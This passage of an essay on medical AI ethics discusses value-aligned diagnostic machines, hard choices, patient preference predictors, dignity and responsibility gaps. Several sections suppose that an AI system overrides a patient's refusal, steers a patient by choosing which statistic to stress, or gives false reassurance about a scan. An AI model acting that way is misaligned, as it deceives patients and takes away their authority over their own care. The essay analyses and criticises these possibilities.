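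People also change their minds. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process, and the papers they reviewed discuss how values can change while a system is in use. Suppose Marcus books surgery and then asks to cancel it the evening before. He may have realized he cares more about his sex life than he thought, or he may just be afraid of the operation. *The self-unalignment problem* points out that people's wants conflict, which makes "do what the human wants" an unclear instruction. A machine that attributed his request to fear could be right about his values. Yet choosing which of his conflicting wants to act on is part of running his own life, and he could reasonably object to software that did it for him.

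Finally, a patient may never mention something that changes how they would judge a treatment. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of a treatment that can make fingers or limbs swell, which a pianist, a professional runner and a teacher would probably judge differently. A machine can ask about a patient's job, but it can't ask about everything that might matter.

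A patient may state her priority but not the reason for it. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, who puts a longer life ahead of comfort because she hopes to see her granddaughter's birth. A machine designed to maximise length of life seems to match that priority, but if chemotherapy could not keep her alive until the birth, the extra weeks might be worth little to her. Her doctor, Bob, therefore can't tell from the machine's goal alone whether to defer to its recommendation. If he follows it whenever its goal matches her stated preference, he still risks acting paternalistically.

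Better questions would close much of this gap, and it would disappear if the machine somehow knew every relevant circumstance. For some choices, however, there may be nothing yet for the machine to know.

### Choices in which neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a person's values sometimes fail to rank her options until she chooses. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls two options "on a par" when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and their overall value is similar. Her examples include choosing between careers in medicine and architecture. The choice between surgery and monitoring might be another example for a man less certain than Marcus.

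*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) sets out the standard test for telling such options from equally good ones. Suppose a man has no preference between surgery (A) and monitoring (B). A new technique then slightly lowers the risk of incontinence, and he prefers this improved surgery (A+) to A. If A and B had been equally good, he would have to prefer A+ to B as well, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If he still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equally good.

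A machine that gives each option a total score can't represent a patient for whom surgery is neither better than monitoring, nor worse, nor exactly as good, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal. Some systems avoid total scores by listing every option that no other option beats on every count, a method known as Pareto optimisation. Their list would include both surgery and monitoring. But a patient with a painful rash might choose between leaving it alone and using an ointment that cures it but smells faintly of tar. The list would include both of those options too, although most people would find the choice easy.

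Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices. Wang thinks language models need separate treatment because they can discuss both sides and say that a choice is hard. If a system ranks the options in a hard choice anyway, it misrepresents the person's values. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang calls a forced ranking of options that are on a par "a kind of value distortion".

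Her account of how people settle these choices matters most for the patient. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* uses the example of choosing a partner to explain that people can commit or drift. Someone who commits to Harry puts her very self behind him, and this makes him the best partner for her, although he was only on a par with Tom and Dick before. If she drifts into a relationship with Harry instead, she chooses him without making him any better than the others.

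If Chang is right, a man who commits to monitoring gives himself a new reason to prefer it. A machine might predict his decision perfectly, but the prediction would not make that commitment for him. Until he commits, there is no correct ranking of his options for even an accurate machine with good values to find.

Some philosophers disagree, holding that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better, in which case a well-informed machine could find out for them. Wang rejects this view and describes it as a minority one, but also criticises Chang for not specifying which kinds of AI she has in mind, or why a machine that chooses for people needs to recognise hard choices. In medicine, at least one reason is that a machine that recognises a hard choice can stop and ask the patient.

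A machine can't always stop to ask, and Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. A self-driving car has to pick its path at every moment, but a man with a slow-growing tumour usually has time to think.

Chang expects machines to make more and more choices for people, and she wants them to bring in a human when the choice is hard, rather than for every decision. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* draws on her work to argue that the case for delegating a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, not on how high the stakes are. Giving antibiotics for bacterial meningitis is a matter of life and death but rarely a hard choice. Deciding whether to take a drug that relieves back pain but dulls concentration may be much harder.

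### Would the machine simply defer?

A good enough machine might never override a competent patient. If patients value making their own decisions, a machine with their values would respect that and cancel the woman's biopsy when she asked. A contributor to *General alignment plus human values*, an online discussion about AI safety, compares such a machine to a well-motivated personal assistant, who describes the options truthfully and asks the person which one to take. If the machine behaves like this, the argument's third step, that it will sometimes act against what the patient wants, is false.

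Suppose, though, that the hospital lets the machine decide when to defer to the patient. It cancels the biopsy today because it judges that respecting her refusal is best. Next month, when the nodule has grown, it might judge differently, and she would have no way to stop it. Even if the machine never overrides her, her refusal stands only as long as the machine judges that it should.

The hospital could instead build the system so that nothing goes ahead without her consent, whatever the machine recommends. Her wish would then be secure, but the machine would no longer make the final decision. The objection shows that a value-aligned machine might override patients very rarely, but it doesn't follow that patients would keep their authority under a machine that was free to override them.

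Doctors, too, may override a patient's refusal if they find that she lacks the capacity to decide. But rules limit when they can do this, and the patient or her family can challenge the finding. If a machine could declare a patient incompetent whenever she disagreed with it, and nobody could contest that, the machine would in effect have the final say. A hospital that wants patients to keep their authority therefore can't leave judgements about capacity to the machine alone.

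The machine could also steer the patient's decision and then defer to it. The contributor imagines a machine that can predict every answer a person would give, including how her answers would change with the order of the questions, and suggests that it should first ask how she wants to be asked. In Marcus's case, the machine could stress that fewer than 3 in 100 men die of the disease whichever option they choose, or that monitoring doubles the chance of spread. Both statements fit the study that Parsons cites. If the machine could predict which one would persuade Marcus, it could lead him to the option it considered best and then carry out his decision. Requiring it to present all the figures in a fixed format would limit this steering but probably wouldn't prevent it.

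There is some evidence that people want control even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rank several equally accurate systems. The favourite reasoned as a thoughtful person would, was easy to understand and let the user modify it. The same system without the option to modify it came second. The systems were imaginary and the sample was small, but the result suggests that some people might not be satisfied with an assurance that a machine will defer.

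### The patient's say and the doctor's

Doctors also go against their patients' wishes, for most of the same reasons. A doctor may act on what Marcus would want if he were calmer, assume that he has the priorities of her average patient, or never learn that he plays the piano. Replacing "a value-aligned machine" with "a doctor with good values" in the numbered argument leaves every step about as plausible. The conclusion that a human must keep the final say is therefore too broad, because the argument supports leaving the final say only with the patient.

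Parsons gives the doctor a larger role because, in his view, AI can present the options and the statistics, but a doctor knows the person. Marcus's doctor knows that he copes badly with uncertainty, and Tomás's has managed his heart failure for years. Such knowledge is a good reason to want a doctor's advice, although a patient who sees someone different at every visit benefits less. It is not a reason to let the doctor decide. Tomás's doctor made a better recommendation because she knew him, but he could still have turned it down.

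The argument leaves some decisions with doctors. If Tomás had asked for surgery, a surgeon could have refused because of his heart. The argument does not rule out a machine refusing for the same reason, since his wish would not have bound the surgeon either. Keeping a human in charge of such refusals would need a different justification, such as the chance that the machine is wrong about the risk.

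### What a wish cannot change

*Owning Decisions*, an article about who can take responsibility for decisions made with AI support, distinguishes disagreements about facts from disagreements in which the system has the facts right but evaluates them differently from its user. A patient who thinks the machine has misread his biopsy needs evidence, because his wishes can't change what the biopsy shows. But if he accepts the reading and objects that the machine gives too little weight to his peace of mind, he doesn't need evidence to support his objection.

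The argument therefore gives a hospital no reason to keep a human in charge of the finding itself, but it does apply to the decisions around the finding, starting with whether to test. A patient who refuses a biopsy may never have a finding. The argument also applies to diagnostic labels that depend on convention. A patient can't change the result of his growth-hormone test, but he can ask his doctors not to treat a borderline number as an illness.

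Disclosure is more difficult. Stanford HAI asks whether a doctor should mention a concern about a borderline scan, or say there is nothing to worry about, when the patient wants above all to avoid an unnecessary procedure. Her wish to avoid a procedure does not mean she would rather not know about the scan. If the doctor tells her, she can still decline the procedure, whereas false reassurance takes that decision away from her. A machine could easily give false reassurance by inferring from her dislike of procedures that it should report a clear scan. Silence would respect her wishes only if she had asked not to hear about uncertain results.

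### Patients who cannot say what they want

An unconscious patient has no current wishes that a machine could go against. When adults lose the capacity to decide, a surrogate, often a close relative, usually decides for them. In many countries the surrogate must use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they'd had capacity, and the moral claim that this is the right decision to make.

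Surrogates answer the question wrongly in about a third of cases, according to a systematic review that the article cites. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that many also find the responsibility very stressful. Advance directives, in which people set out their wishes while they are well, are of limited help. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the reasons for and against such predictors, points out that most people never write a directive, and that existing ones often don't cover the situation that arises.

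A machine might make better guesses. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this idea to 2007, but Annette Rid and David Wendler made the formal proposal for a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model could then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics, such as age, education and religion, to estimate what that patient would probably want.

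Critics object that this threatens the patient's autonomy. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, treatment should depend on the individual's own values and not on broad correlations with race, age or social class. An accurate model would not necessarily meet this objection. Suppose 70 of 100 people with a patient's characteristics would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke. A model that predicts refusal for all 100, using no other information about them, is right 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than surrogates are. All 30 of its errors affect people who would have wanted the ventilator. Surrogates make about as many errors, but a daughter who knows that her father would want every chance can prevent that error in his case.

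Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor based on the individual patient, which they call a P4. It is a language model trained further on material the patient has left behind, such as social media posts. This partly answers the objection about demographics, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the idea and proposes another AI tool. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the P4 and points out that there is often no medically superior option, so the decision depends on how the patient would have weighed the risks and benefits.

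A personalised predictor's choice could still differ from the patient's, for reasons that also apply to conscious patients. A man's posts may never have mentioned anything like a ventilator, and they may make him seem bolder than he is in private. People may also feel differently about a disability once they have it, and nobody can check the prediction by asking him. If Chang is right about hard choices, his values may not have favoured either option. The machine could still guess which one he would have picked, but it would be wrong to present that guess as something his values had already settled.

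The divergence argument supports surrogates much less than competent patients, because nobody is bound by a surrogate's own wishes about the treatment. If a predictor were right 85 percent of the time and relatives 67 percent, substituted judgement would favour the predictor, and relatives would need some other claim to decide, such as their relationship with the patient. Until there is evidence that a predictor is more accurate than relatives, a hospital would do better to give the prediction to the surrogate, who may know why it doesn't fit. A predictor can't help in this way with a baby, who has no earlier values to predict.

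People could settle part of this in advance. A woman could name her sister as her surrogate, allow a predictor to use her messages, and say which to follow if the two conflict. Some patients who seem unable to decide may be able to with help, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* considers how digital tools could provide that help. Someone with mild dementia might get lost in a long consent form but be able to answer two plain questions after a short video. A hospital should try this kind of help before it relies on a prediction from a surrogate or a machine.

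## What dignity requires when a machine makes the diagnosis

Suppose software reads the biopsy of the woman with the seven-week cough and correctly reports lung cancer. She can still accept or refuse any treatment, but she could object to how the hospital dealt with her, perhaps because she got the result through an app or because nobody could tell her what it was based on. These objections are about her dignity, meaning her standing as someone owed respect, and more accurate software would not resolve them.

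People make at least four different claims about machine diagnosis in the name of dignity:

1. A hospital must recognise each patient as a particular person, and not only as a member of a class.
2. A hospital owes the patient reasons for a diagnosis and a chance to answer back.
3. A grave judgement should come from someone who can grasp what it means to receive it.
4. A hospital should not reduce its clinicians to signing off a machine's outputs.

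Dignity requires a human to make the diagnosis only where two other responses are not enough. A hospital could let the software decide and have a human explain the result and listen to the patient. It could also change the software or the rules for using it.

### Patients as particular people

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that a diagnosis has to concern a particular person. They build on the bioethicists Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality, a set of duties that follow from its purpose of helping a sick person. Illness makes people depend on someone else's skill. Clinicians who enter the profession publicly promise to use that skill for the patient's good, and keeping the promise means answering three questions: what could be wrong, what could be done about it, and what should be done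 for this patient.

Software can help identify possible diagnoses and treatments because it has learned patterns from many earlier patients. But Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what is right in a particular case, and that only someone who can bear responsibility for the patient can exercise that wisdom. They conclude that a clinician has to interpret the software's output in light of each patient's life and values.

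Medicine already puts people into classes, and hardly anyone complains. A laboratory calls a man anaemic because his haemoglobin falls below a range derived from other people's blood. A doctor who suspects cancer in a woman because she is 62 and used to smoke is also relying on what happened to other people. Treating her as an individual can't mean ignoring such patterns, because nobody could diagnose her without them.

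Treating a patient as an individual could mean taking more of the facts about her into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 of every 100 people with her age, smoking history and X-ray have cancer, but 30 of every 100 do among those who have also lost weight. Both figures describe groups, but the second fits her better if she has lost weight. Software that uses 200 facts about her could place her in a much smaller group than a doctor who remembers ten. In that respect, the software might treat her more as an individual than the doctor does.

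This fails when the software lacks an important fact or misreads it. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) describes a system for predicting pneumonia deaths that learned to class patients with asthma as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its data. Such a pattern can arise if hospitals treat asthmatic patients more intensively, so that fewer of them die. A patient sent home as low risk for this reason could fairly complain that she had been misclassified.

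Diagnostic software can also shift to patients the job of pointing out what makes them different. In *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, de Boer and Kudina (2022) distinguish "hard" impacts, such as the number of misdiagnoses, from "soft" ones, such as what doctors and patients come to expect of each other. Because the software works with quantifiable data, they expect a patient's own experience of illness to drop into the background unless she insists on it. Developers often describe this role as empowerment. It would suit a confident patient better than one who speaks the doctor's language poorly or has learned that doctors don't listen. De Boer and Kudina analyse anticipated concerns and did not observe clinics, so this is a risk to look for rather than an established effect.

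The risk is most serious when a score counts against the patient's word. Some US programmes estimate how likely a patient is to misuse opioid painkillers. A patient could truthfully report severe pain and still go without relief because her score was high. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, treat this as a case of epistemic injustice, in which people wrongly deny someone credibility as a source of knowledge. Comparing a patient's blood test with the laboratory's haemoglobin range does not discredit what she says, which helps explain why people don't find it insulting.

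Insisting on a human diagnosis can also wrong patients. If the software missed 5 of 50 cancers and doctors missed 10, a hospital that relied on its doctors to give patients individual attention would miss five more cancers. Those five patients would have good reason to feel disrespected. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that a clinician who ignores a demonstrably more accurate tool without good reason fails professionally, but they hold that the duty is to use the tool, not to defer to it.

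Their own three questions suggest a narrower conclusion. Their remarks about practical wisdom concern management, meaning what should be done for the patient. They give much less support to a doctor's authority over diagnosis, which tools have long helped with.

### Reasons, and a chance to answer back

Patients have practical uses for an explanation. A patient may find a diagnosis easier to believe, and chemotherapy easier to keep up, if her doctor can tell her why she needs it. Without reasons, she can't tell whether the hospital has overlooked something. She could also complain of disrespect, because people who won't explain a decision that changes her life act as if her understanding of it did not matter.

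Salloch and Eriksen want doctors to treat patients as "fellow workers" in interpreting a machine's output. The phrase comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Immanuel Kant, in which reasoning with other people means making claims they can question and taking their replies seriously. In ordinary shared decision-making, the patient contributes values, but Salloch and Eriksen think she can also help work out what is true. A patient with no medical training can ask her doctor, "Why do you agree with the software?", and the doctor then has to find a reason.

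Salloch and Eriksen hope that patients' questions will reduce doctors' automation bias. Research on accountability suggests that people think more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but can't predict which ones. But Salloch and Eriksen acknowledge that earlier attempts to make users of decision software more accountable did little to reduce the bias. They cite no trial in which patients' questions led doctors to catch more errors, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

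Many patients are too ill or frightened to question anyone, and some simply want to hear what the doctor thinks. Salloch and Eriksen reply that inviting a patient to reason does not make her liable if the decision turns out badly. She also has no duty to accept, so the doctor can leave the invitation open if she would rather not take it up today.

De Boer and Kudina distinguish systems that only some people understand, such as their developers, from systems whose route to an answer nobody can trace. Training doctors could help only with the first kind. De Boer and Kudina also quote the opposing view that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing of whether something works.

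Doctors have long used treatments that nobody can fully explain, such as lithium for bipolar disorder. But they can point to trials of lithium, and they know which facts about the patient made it a suitable choice. With opaque software, a doctor may not know which facts affected the diagnosis. If a patient says that the shadow on her scan is an old scar from pneumonia, nobody may be able to tell her whether the software accounted for that.

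Salloch and Eriksen think that what counts as an explanation depends on who receives it. A patient might learn that the software finds patterns, that experts labelled the data it learned from, or that its designers tried to avoid missed cases. They think this can be enough to establish trust, and they consider an explanation successful if it does so. This standard is too low, because a misleading explanation can also establish trust, and the woman could not learn from any of those facts whether an old scar had caused a wrong result.

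A patient would benefit less from knowing how the software works than from knowing how often it is wrong about people like her, what evidence supports the finding, and what further evidence would change the finding. Her doctor may be able to provide all of this without understanding the software, by comparing the new scan with an old one or arranging a biopsy.

Language models pose a different problem because they can produce fluent reasons for almost any conclusion. As Basu's trials suggested, a model can mention a patient's values without giving them much weight. The reasons it gives may have little to do with how it arrived at its advice, so a patient could refute them without changing the advice.

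A patient's chance to challenge a diagnosis is worth little unless someone can act on what she says. The software could issue its finding without a doctor's prior approval, as long as a person with the authority to reopen it could step in when the patient objects. That person would sometimes only need to order another test. But if the patient could appeal only to the same software, her objection would succeed only if the software could already identify it as valid, and nobody at the hospital would have listened to her.

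### Hearing a grave diagnosis

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a philosophical paper, argues that a machine's lack of empathy affects the diagnosis itself. The paper draws on Kant, who thought that sympathy helps people notice what matters morally by showing them what a situation feels like to the person in it. It applies this idea to deciding which conditions to consider and which to investigate first. Both decisions depend partly on how a mistake would affect the patient. Slight numbness in the fingers, for example, might threaten a surgeon's livelihood but not a retired teacher's. The paper argues that software has no first-hand experience of human interests and would therefore struggle to interpret them even if patients described them.

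Doctors, like machines, have not lived their patients' lives. A healthy 35-year-old oncologist may never have feared for her own life. The paper accepts that empathy needs only a close resemblance between two people's feelings, and a doctor who has been frightened or bereaved can draw on that experience. Still, researchers can test how well doctors and machines understand patients, and doctors sometimes do badly. For example, they overestimated how many breast-cancer patients would make keeping the breast their top priority.

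Empathy is also biased, since people feel more of it for those who resemble them. The paper's answer is that Kant wanted people to correct for this by seeking out those they would rather avoid, including the sick and the poor. This is good advice for doctors, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor ignores it.

The paper concludes that AI should not serve as a general diagnostic tool and that doctors should supervise it closely. This conclusion is harder to defend if it rests on the worry that machines can't name a wide range of diseases, because o1 and MAI-DxO did so more often than doctors in recent tests on written cases. But the tests did not measure whether the machines prioritized the conditions that mattered most to each patient, so that part of the argument remains unresolved.

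Empathy probably matters more when the patient hears the result. Omeljančiuk and colleagues draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom another person's suffering is a call that demands a response. Software can process signs of distress, but they argue that it can't receive them as a call for help. A patient might find a chatbot more attentive than a busy doctor, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues regard the trust this creates as an illusion, because the chatbot has no obligations to her.

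This is a good reason to have a person in the room, but that person need not have made the diagnosis. Lung cancer is ordinarily confirmed by a pathologist who identifies the cells under a microscope and whom the patient usually never meets. The doctor who breaks the news may be unable to read the slide. Few patients would find this insulting if the doctor understood the result, answered their questions and gave them time to take it in. A doctor could do the same when software makes the diagnosis.

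A human pathologist knows what cancer means, but may not be thinking about the patient at all while reading the sixtieth slide of the day. If the pathologist's understanding of the patient's situation affects neither the reading of the slide nor how the patient hears the result, it's hard to see what respect it adds.

Some patients would rather have no one present when they receive a diagnosis. Hatherley cites two studies in which people preferred to discuss sensitive information with a computer rather than a clinician. Someone with a sexually transmitted infection might rather read the result alone than watch a doctor react to it. A machine might also spare a patient from one doctor's prejudice, though software can learn prejudices from its data and apply them to far more people than one doctor sees. A hospital should therefore offer to have a person present and let the patient decline.

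### Doctors who only sign

Sparrow and Hatherley (2020) worry in *High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* that a patient could come to see her doctor as the "handmaiden to an AI". If the AI were really choosing her treatment, she might find it hard to believe that the doctor was caring for her. The doctor could still care about her, as a friend might, but Sparrow and Hatherley think that caring for a patient takes more than that.

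A hospital could get doctors to defer to the software without ever ordering them to. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe image-reading systems that move on automatically when a doctor accepts a finding but require a justification when the doctor disagrees. In a busy clinic, the doctor would soon be passing results along without interpreting them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want disagreeing to be as easy as agreeing, but this would improve diagnoses only if enough of the extra overrides were right.

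Accepting a machine's results less clearly demeans a doctor. Doctors already accept many laboratory results they can't check, such as potassium levels. Losing skilled work still matters, and Hatherley identifies low professional autonomy as a key factor in doctors' burnout. That gives hospitals a reason to design doctors' jobs carefully. But if software alone read X-rays better than radiologists did, with or without its help, a radiologist's wish for satisfying work would not justify missing more cancers.

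Pretending that a doctor has checked a result is a more serious wrong. If a doctor signs a hundred reports a day without time to read them, the hospital is asking the doctor to vouch for judgements the doctor never made, and patients are relying on a check that did not happen. The hospital could end the pretence by removing the signature and telling patients that software issues the result. To keep a human decision-maker, it would instead have to give the doctor enough time, information and freedom to disagree.

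The doctor's authority can also conflict with the patient's sense of dignity. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want hospitals to tell patients when AI contributes to a diagnosis, but they don't think a patient's right to consent should limit which diagnostic tools the clinician uses. Under their approach, the woman could refuse a CT scan but couldn't stop the clinician from using software to read it.

A patient may find it degrading that no human will look at her scan. Telling her that the choice of tools belongs to her doctor would not address that, though the argument has some merit, since patients don't choose the laboratory's equipment either. If a radiologist were available, the hospital could offer her a human reading and tell her whether it was more likely than the machine's to miss a cancer.

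### Whether machines will give doctors time to care

Explaining a diagnosis and listening to the patient take time. In his book *Deep Medicine*, Eric Topol, a cardiologist and prominent advocate of medical AI, argues that AI will free time for this by taking over paperwork and routine analysis. Hatherley reports Topol's figures for US clinics, where visits average seven minutes for an established patient and twelve for a new one. He also cites an estimate from the Institute for Public Policy Research that AI will save frontline health workers between 11 and 57 percent of their time.

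Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that patients will benefit from the time software saves. Suppose a doctor spends twelve minutes on each patient, seven talking and five on records, so she can see 20 patients in a four-hour session. If software cuts the record-keeping to two minutes, the clinic could give each patient ten minutes of conversation, or keep the conversations at seven minutes and see 26 patients.

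Sparrow and Hatherley expect clinics to see more patients. For-profit clinics have a financial reason to do so, and public ones face pressure to control costs and widen access. Managers can also count patients more easily than they can measure care. Seeing six more patients is a benefit, especially if they would otherwise wait for months, but it would not give the other 20 more time with their doctor.

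The software may also save less time than its supporters hope. Staff may have to collect and enter the data it needs, and doctors have to correct its mistakes. Sparrow and Hatherley add that doctors who want to keep the final authority will need to check the software's data and conclusions, which takes their attention away from the patient. In the example, three minutes of checking per patient would use up all the time the software had saved. Requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis could therefore leave less time for the conversation that patients may value more.

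Hatherley thinks hospitals might employ fewer people or have more of them work remotely. At the Mercy Virtual Care Center in St. Louis, doctors and nurses already use monitors to watch patients who are elsewhere. A patient in a remote village might prefer a video call to a three-hour drive, but remote care could also leave her with less chance to talk to a clinician when she wants to.

Topol recognises that managers could use the time AI saves to increase productivity, and he hopes doctors will campaign against it. Sparrow and Hatherley think this hope is naive, because US doctors could not resist managed care in the 1990s or the damage done by electronic records in the 2000s. They are predicting how institutions will behave, and a hospital could prove them wrong by setting minimum appointment lengths before it introduced the software. Without a commitment like this, a hospital has little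 basis for promising that delegating diagnosis will make its care more humane.

### What patients and doctors say they want

The surveys on cancer screening found that few people would leave a machine to read a scan alone. Patients seem less insistent on explanations. Salloch and Eriksen quote a 2021 study by van der Veer and colleagues, which found that patients valued explainable AI less in health care than in other fields, and less than professionals often assumed. This was especially true when patients weighed it against accuracy. Salloch and Eriksen object that the study treats "explainability" as having one fixed meaning. A patient who doesn't care how a program calculates might still want to know why her doctor believes the result.

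Professionals' concerns about decision software are partly about their own work. Salloch and Eriksen cite research in which the most common worries were losing professional autonomy and fitting the software into existing routines. They also quote a clinician who tested a decision tool and doubted that patients could grasp the idea of uncertainty, and they point out that the clinician could have checked this by talking to patients.

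Patients' attitudes can't determine what dignity requires, because people can accept disrespect and can take offense where there is no disrespect. A patient whom doctors have dismissed all her life may expect nothing better, but that doesn't make the next dismissal acceptable. Some patients once sincerely objected to treatment by women doctors, but their discomfort didn't show that a woman's diagnosis violated anyone's dignity. A majority also can't give up a claim on someone else's behalf. If 95 of 100 patients were happy to learn of a cancer from an app, the other five would still have a claim to hear it from a person.

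Attitudes matter in a more limited way, because what counts as an insult depends partly on shared customs. De Boer and Kudina point out that offering a guest a cigarette was good manners in the 1960s but might seem inappropriate today. Hearing a cancer diagnosis from software could become less offensive as people get used to it, or more offensive if hospitals reserved human contact for patients who paid extra. A hospital needs to know how its patients would take such a message now, although it can't learn everything it owes them by asking.

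### When dignity needs a human to decide

The table separates the four claims by what a hospital would have to provide and who could make the finding.

| Claim | What the hospital has to provide | Who could make the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition as a particular person | A way for relevant facts, including the patient's own account, to affect the result | A human or a machine |
| Reasons and a chance to answer back | Evidence she can question, and a person with authority to reopen the finding | A machine at first, but a human if she disputes it |
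| A grave judgement from someone who can grasp it | The offer of a person who understands the result and has time to discuss it | A human or a machine |
| No clinician reduced to signing | A real review, or no pretence of one | A human or a machine |

The table fits findings about a patient's body, such as whether a nodule is cancer. Other findings affect whether people believe her or let her make her own choices. A label of drug misuse can make doctors doubt her reports of pain, and a finding that she lacks capacity can take away her authority over her own care. A human should decide such findings before they take effect, even if the patient has not disputed them, because they can make people less willing to listen to her objections.

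To meet that need, a doctor has to hear the patient's account before deciding and be willing to believe it over the risk score. A doctor who copied the score into the patient's record without speaking to her would have made the decision, but would have treated her no better than the software did.

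## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the woman with the seven-week cough goes home with a clear scan and later turns out to have lung cancer. She will want someone to explain what happened, and perhaps to apologise or compensate her. A doctor can do all of this, and may lose a reputation or a licence over the mistake. Software can produce an apology but faces no penalty. Some doctors consider this the most durable reason for a human to make the final decision, since it would still apply if the software made fewer mistakes than they do.

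### Owning the risk

Andrew Parsons, who described Marcus and Tomás, and Adam Rodman, who helped run the chatbot experiments, made this argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing patients from written cases and health records. But they say the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows" (quoted in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

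Parsons and Rodman start their argument with patient management. Real patients often differ from the people in clinical trials because they have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trial did not measure. A good doctor will therefore sometimes depart from the technically correct choice, and someone has to answer for that. Parsons and Rodman think that a clinician who will have to answer weighs the options differently from a system with nothing at stake. A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

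They also require that the clinician still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome. Much of what hospitals call oversight doesn't meet this requirement. A doctor who signs thirty prepared orders without opening them has a stake in the results but hasn't reasoned about any of the orders.

Having a stake could improve a doctor's judgement or make it worse, and which it does is an empirical question. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer might order a biopsy that the patient does not need. The patient has far more at stake than the doctor, which supports the patient's authority over her care more than the doctor's. Because Parsons and Rodman focus mainly on choosing tests and treatments, their argument gives little reason for a doctor to approve every reading of a scan.

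### The responsibility gap

Philosophers commonly hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. *Artificial intelligence in health care* traces these two conditions back to Aristotle. A person who lost control through recklessness, or was ignorant through negligence, can still be blamed.

A doctor who approves an output they can't assess has little knowledge or control. Suppose the software clears a scan and the doctor sees nothing wrong with it either. The doctor is free to reject the result but has no grounds to, and can't tell what the software might have missed. If the patient has cancer, blaming the doctor seems unfair. The software can't take the blame instead, because it can't feel shame or suffer punishment. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held to account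 for the harm.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that developers can't fill this gap, because a learning machine can change its own rules while people are using it. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, recounts one of Matthias's examples, a program for diagnosing lung cancer that is designed to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this means more false alarms. Some patients will have needless treatment, and nobody seems to be responsible for the harm.

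This example is less troubling than Matthias suggests. Whoever designed the program to miss fewer cancers could have foreseen more false alarms and decided to accept them. Many hospitals could also avoid the problem of rules that change by using a fixed version of the software and testing it first. They might never learn why it missed one woman's cancer, but they could know that it misses about 5 cancers in 50. That is enough to make them responsible for choosing the software.

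*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues instead that ignorance doesn't excuse people who brought it on themselves. A clinic that adopts opaque software gives up some insight into the basis of its diagnoses, while a clinic that refuses it is left with human error and bias. The paper concludes that clinicians and institutions will be culpably ignorant of something whatever they choose. But if every option leaves a doctor ignorant of something, ignorance alone can't be a fault. Failing to ask for the software's error rate would be a fault if the hospital could easily have found it out.

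Someone can also have a duty to answer for a harm without deserving blame. Giubilini discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver broke no rule and could not have prevented the death, yet he owes the family an explanation and an apology. According to Maximilian Kiener, the driver has this duty because he caused the death and had an obligation to guard against hitting people. By contrast, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it had no such obligation, and so owes no apology.

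Hospitals have an obligation to protect their patients. On Kiener's account, a hospital whose software contributes to a missed cancer therefore owes the patient an answer, even if nobody was careless and nobody can be blamed.

### When a signature absorbs the blame

Keeping a doctor in the loop can create the opposite problem, in which the doctor takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" who protects the technology's reputation at their own expense.

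One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which the automatic system had correctly started. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but engineers had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

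A doctor who approves software's diagnoses can be in a similar position. The hospital chose the software, its maker decided what to display, and a manager set the length of the appointment, but the doctor's name is on the report. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In the thyroid case, a specialist who overrides a correct warning could be liable for delaying the diagnosis. Medical Economics reports that researchers describe doctors as in a "no-win" position, because they have to rely on tools they may not fully understand and still bear full accountability.

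Elish's argument still leaves room to blame some doctors who approve a wrong answer. The blame may be fair if the doctor had time to look at the scan and the abnormality was clearly visible. But a hospital can't create real accountability just by requiring a doctor's signature, and the signature may make it harder to see who could have prevented the mistake.

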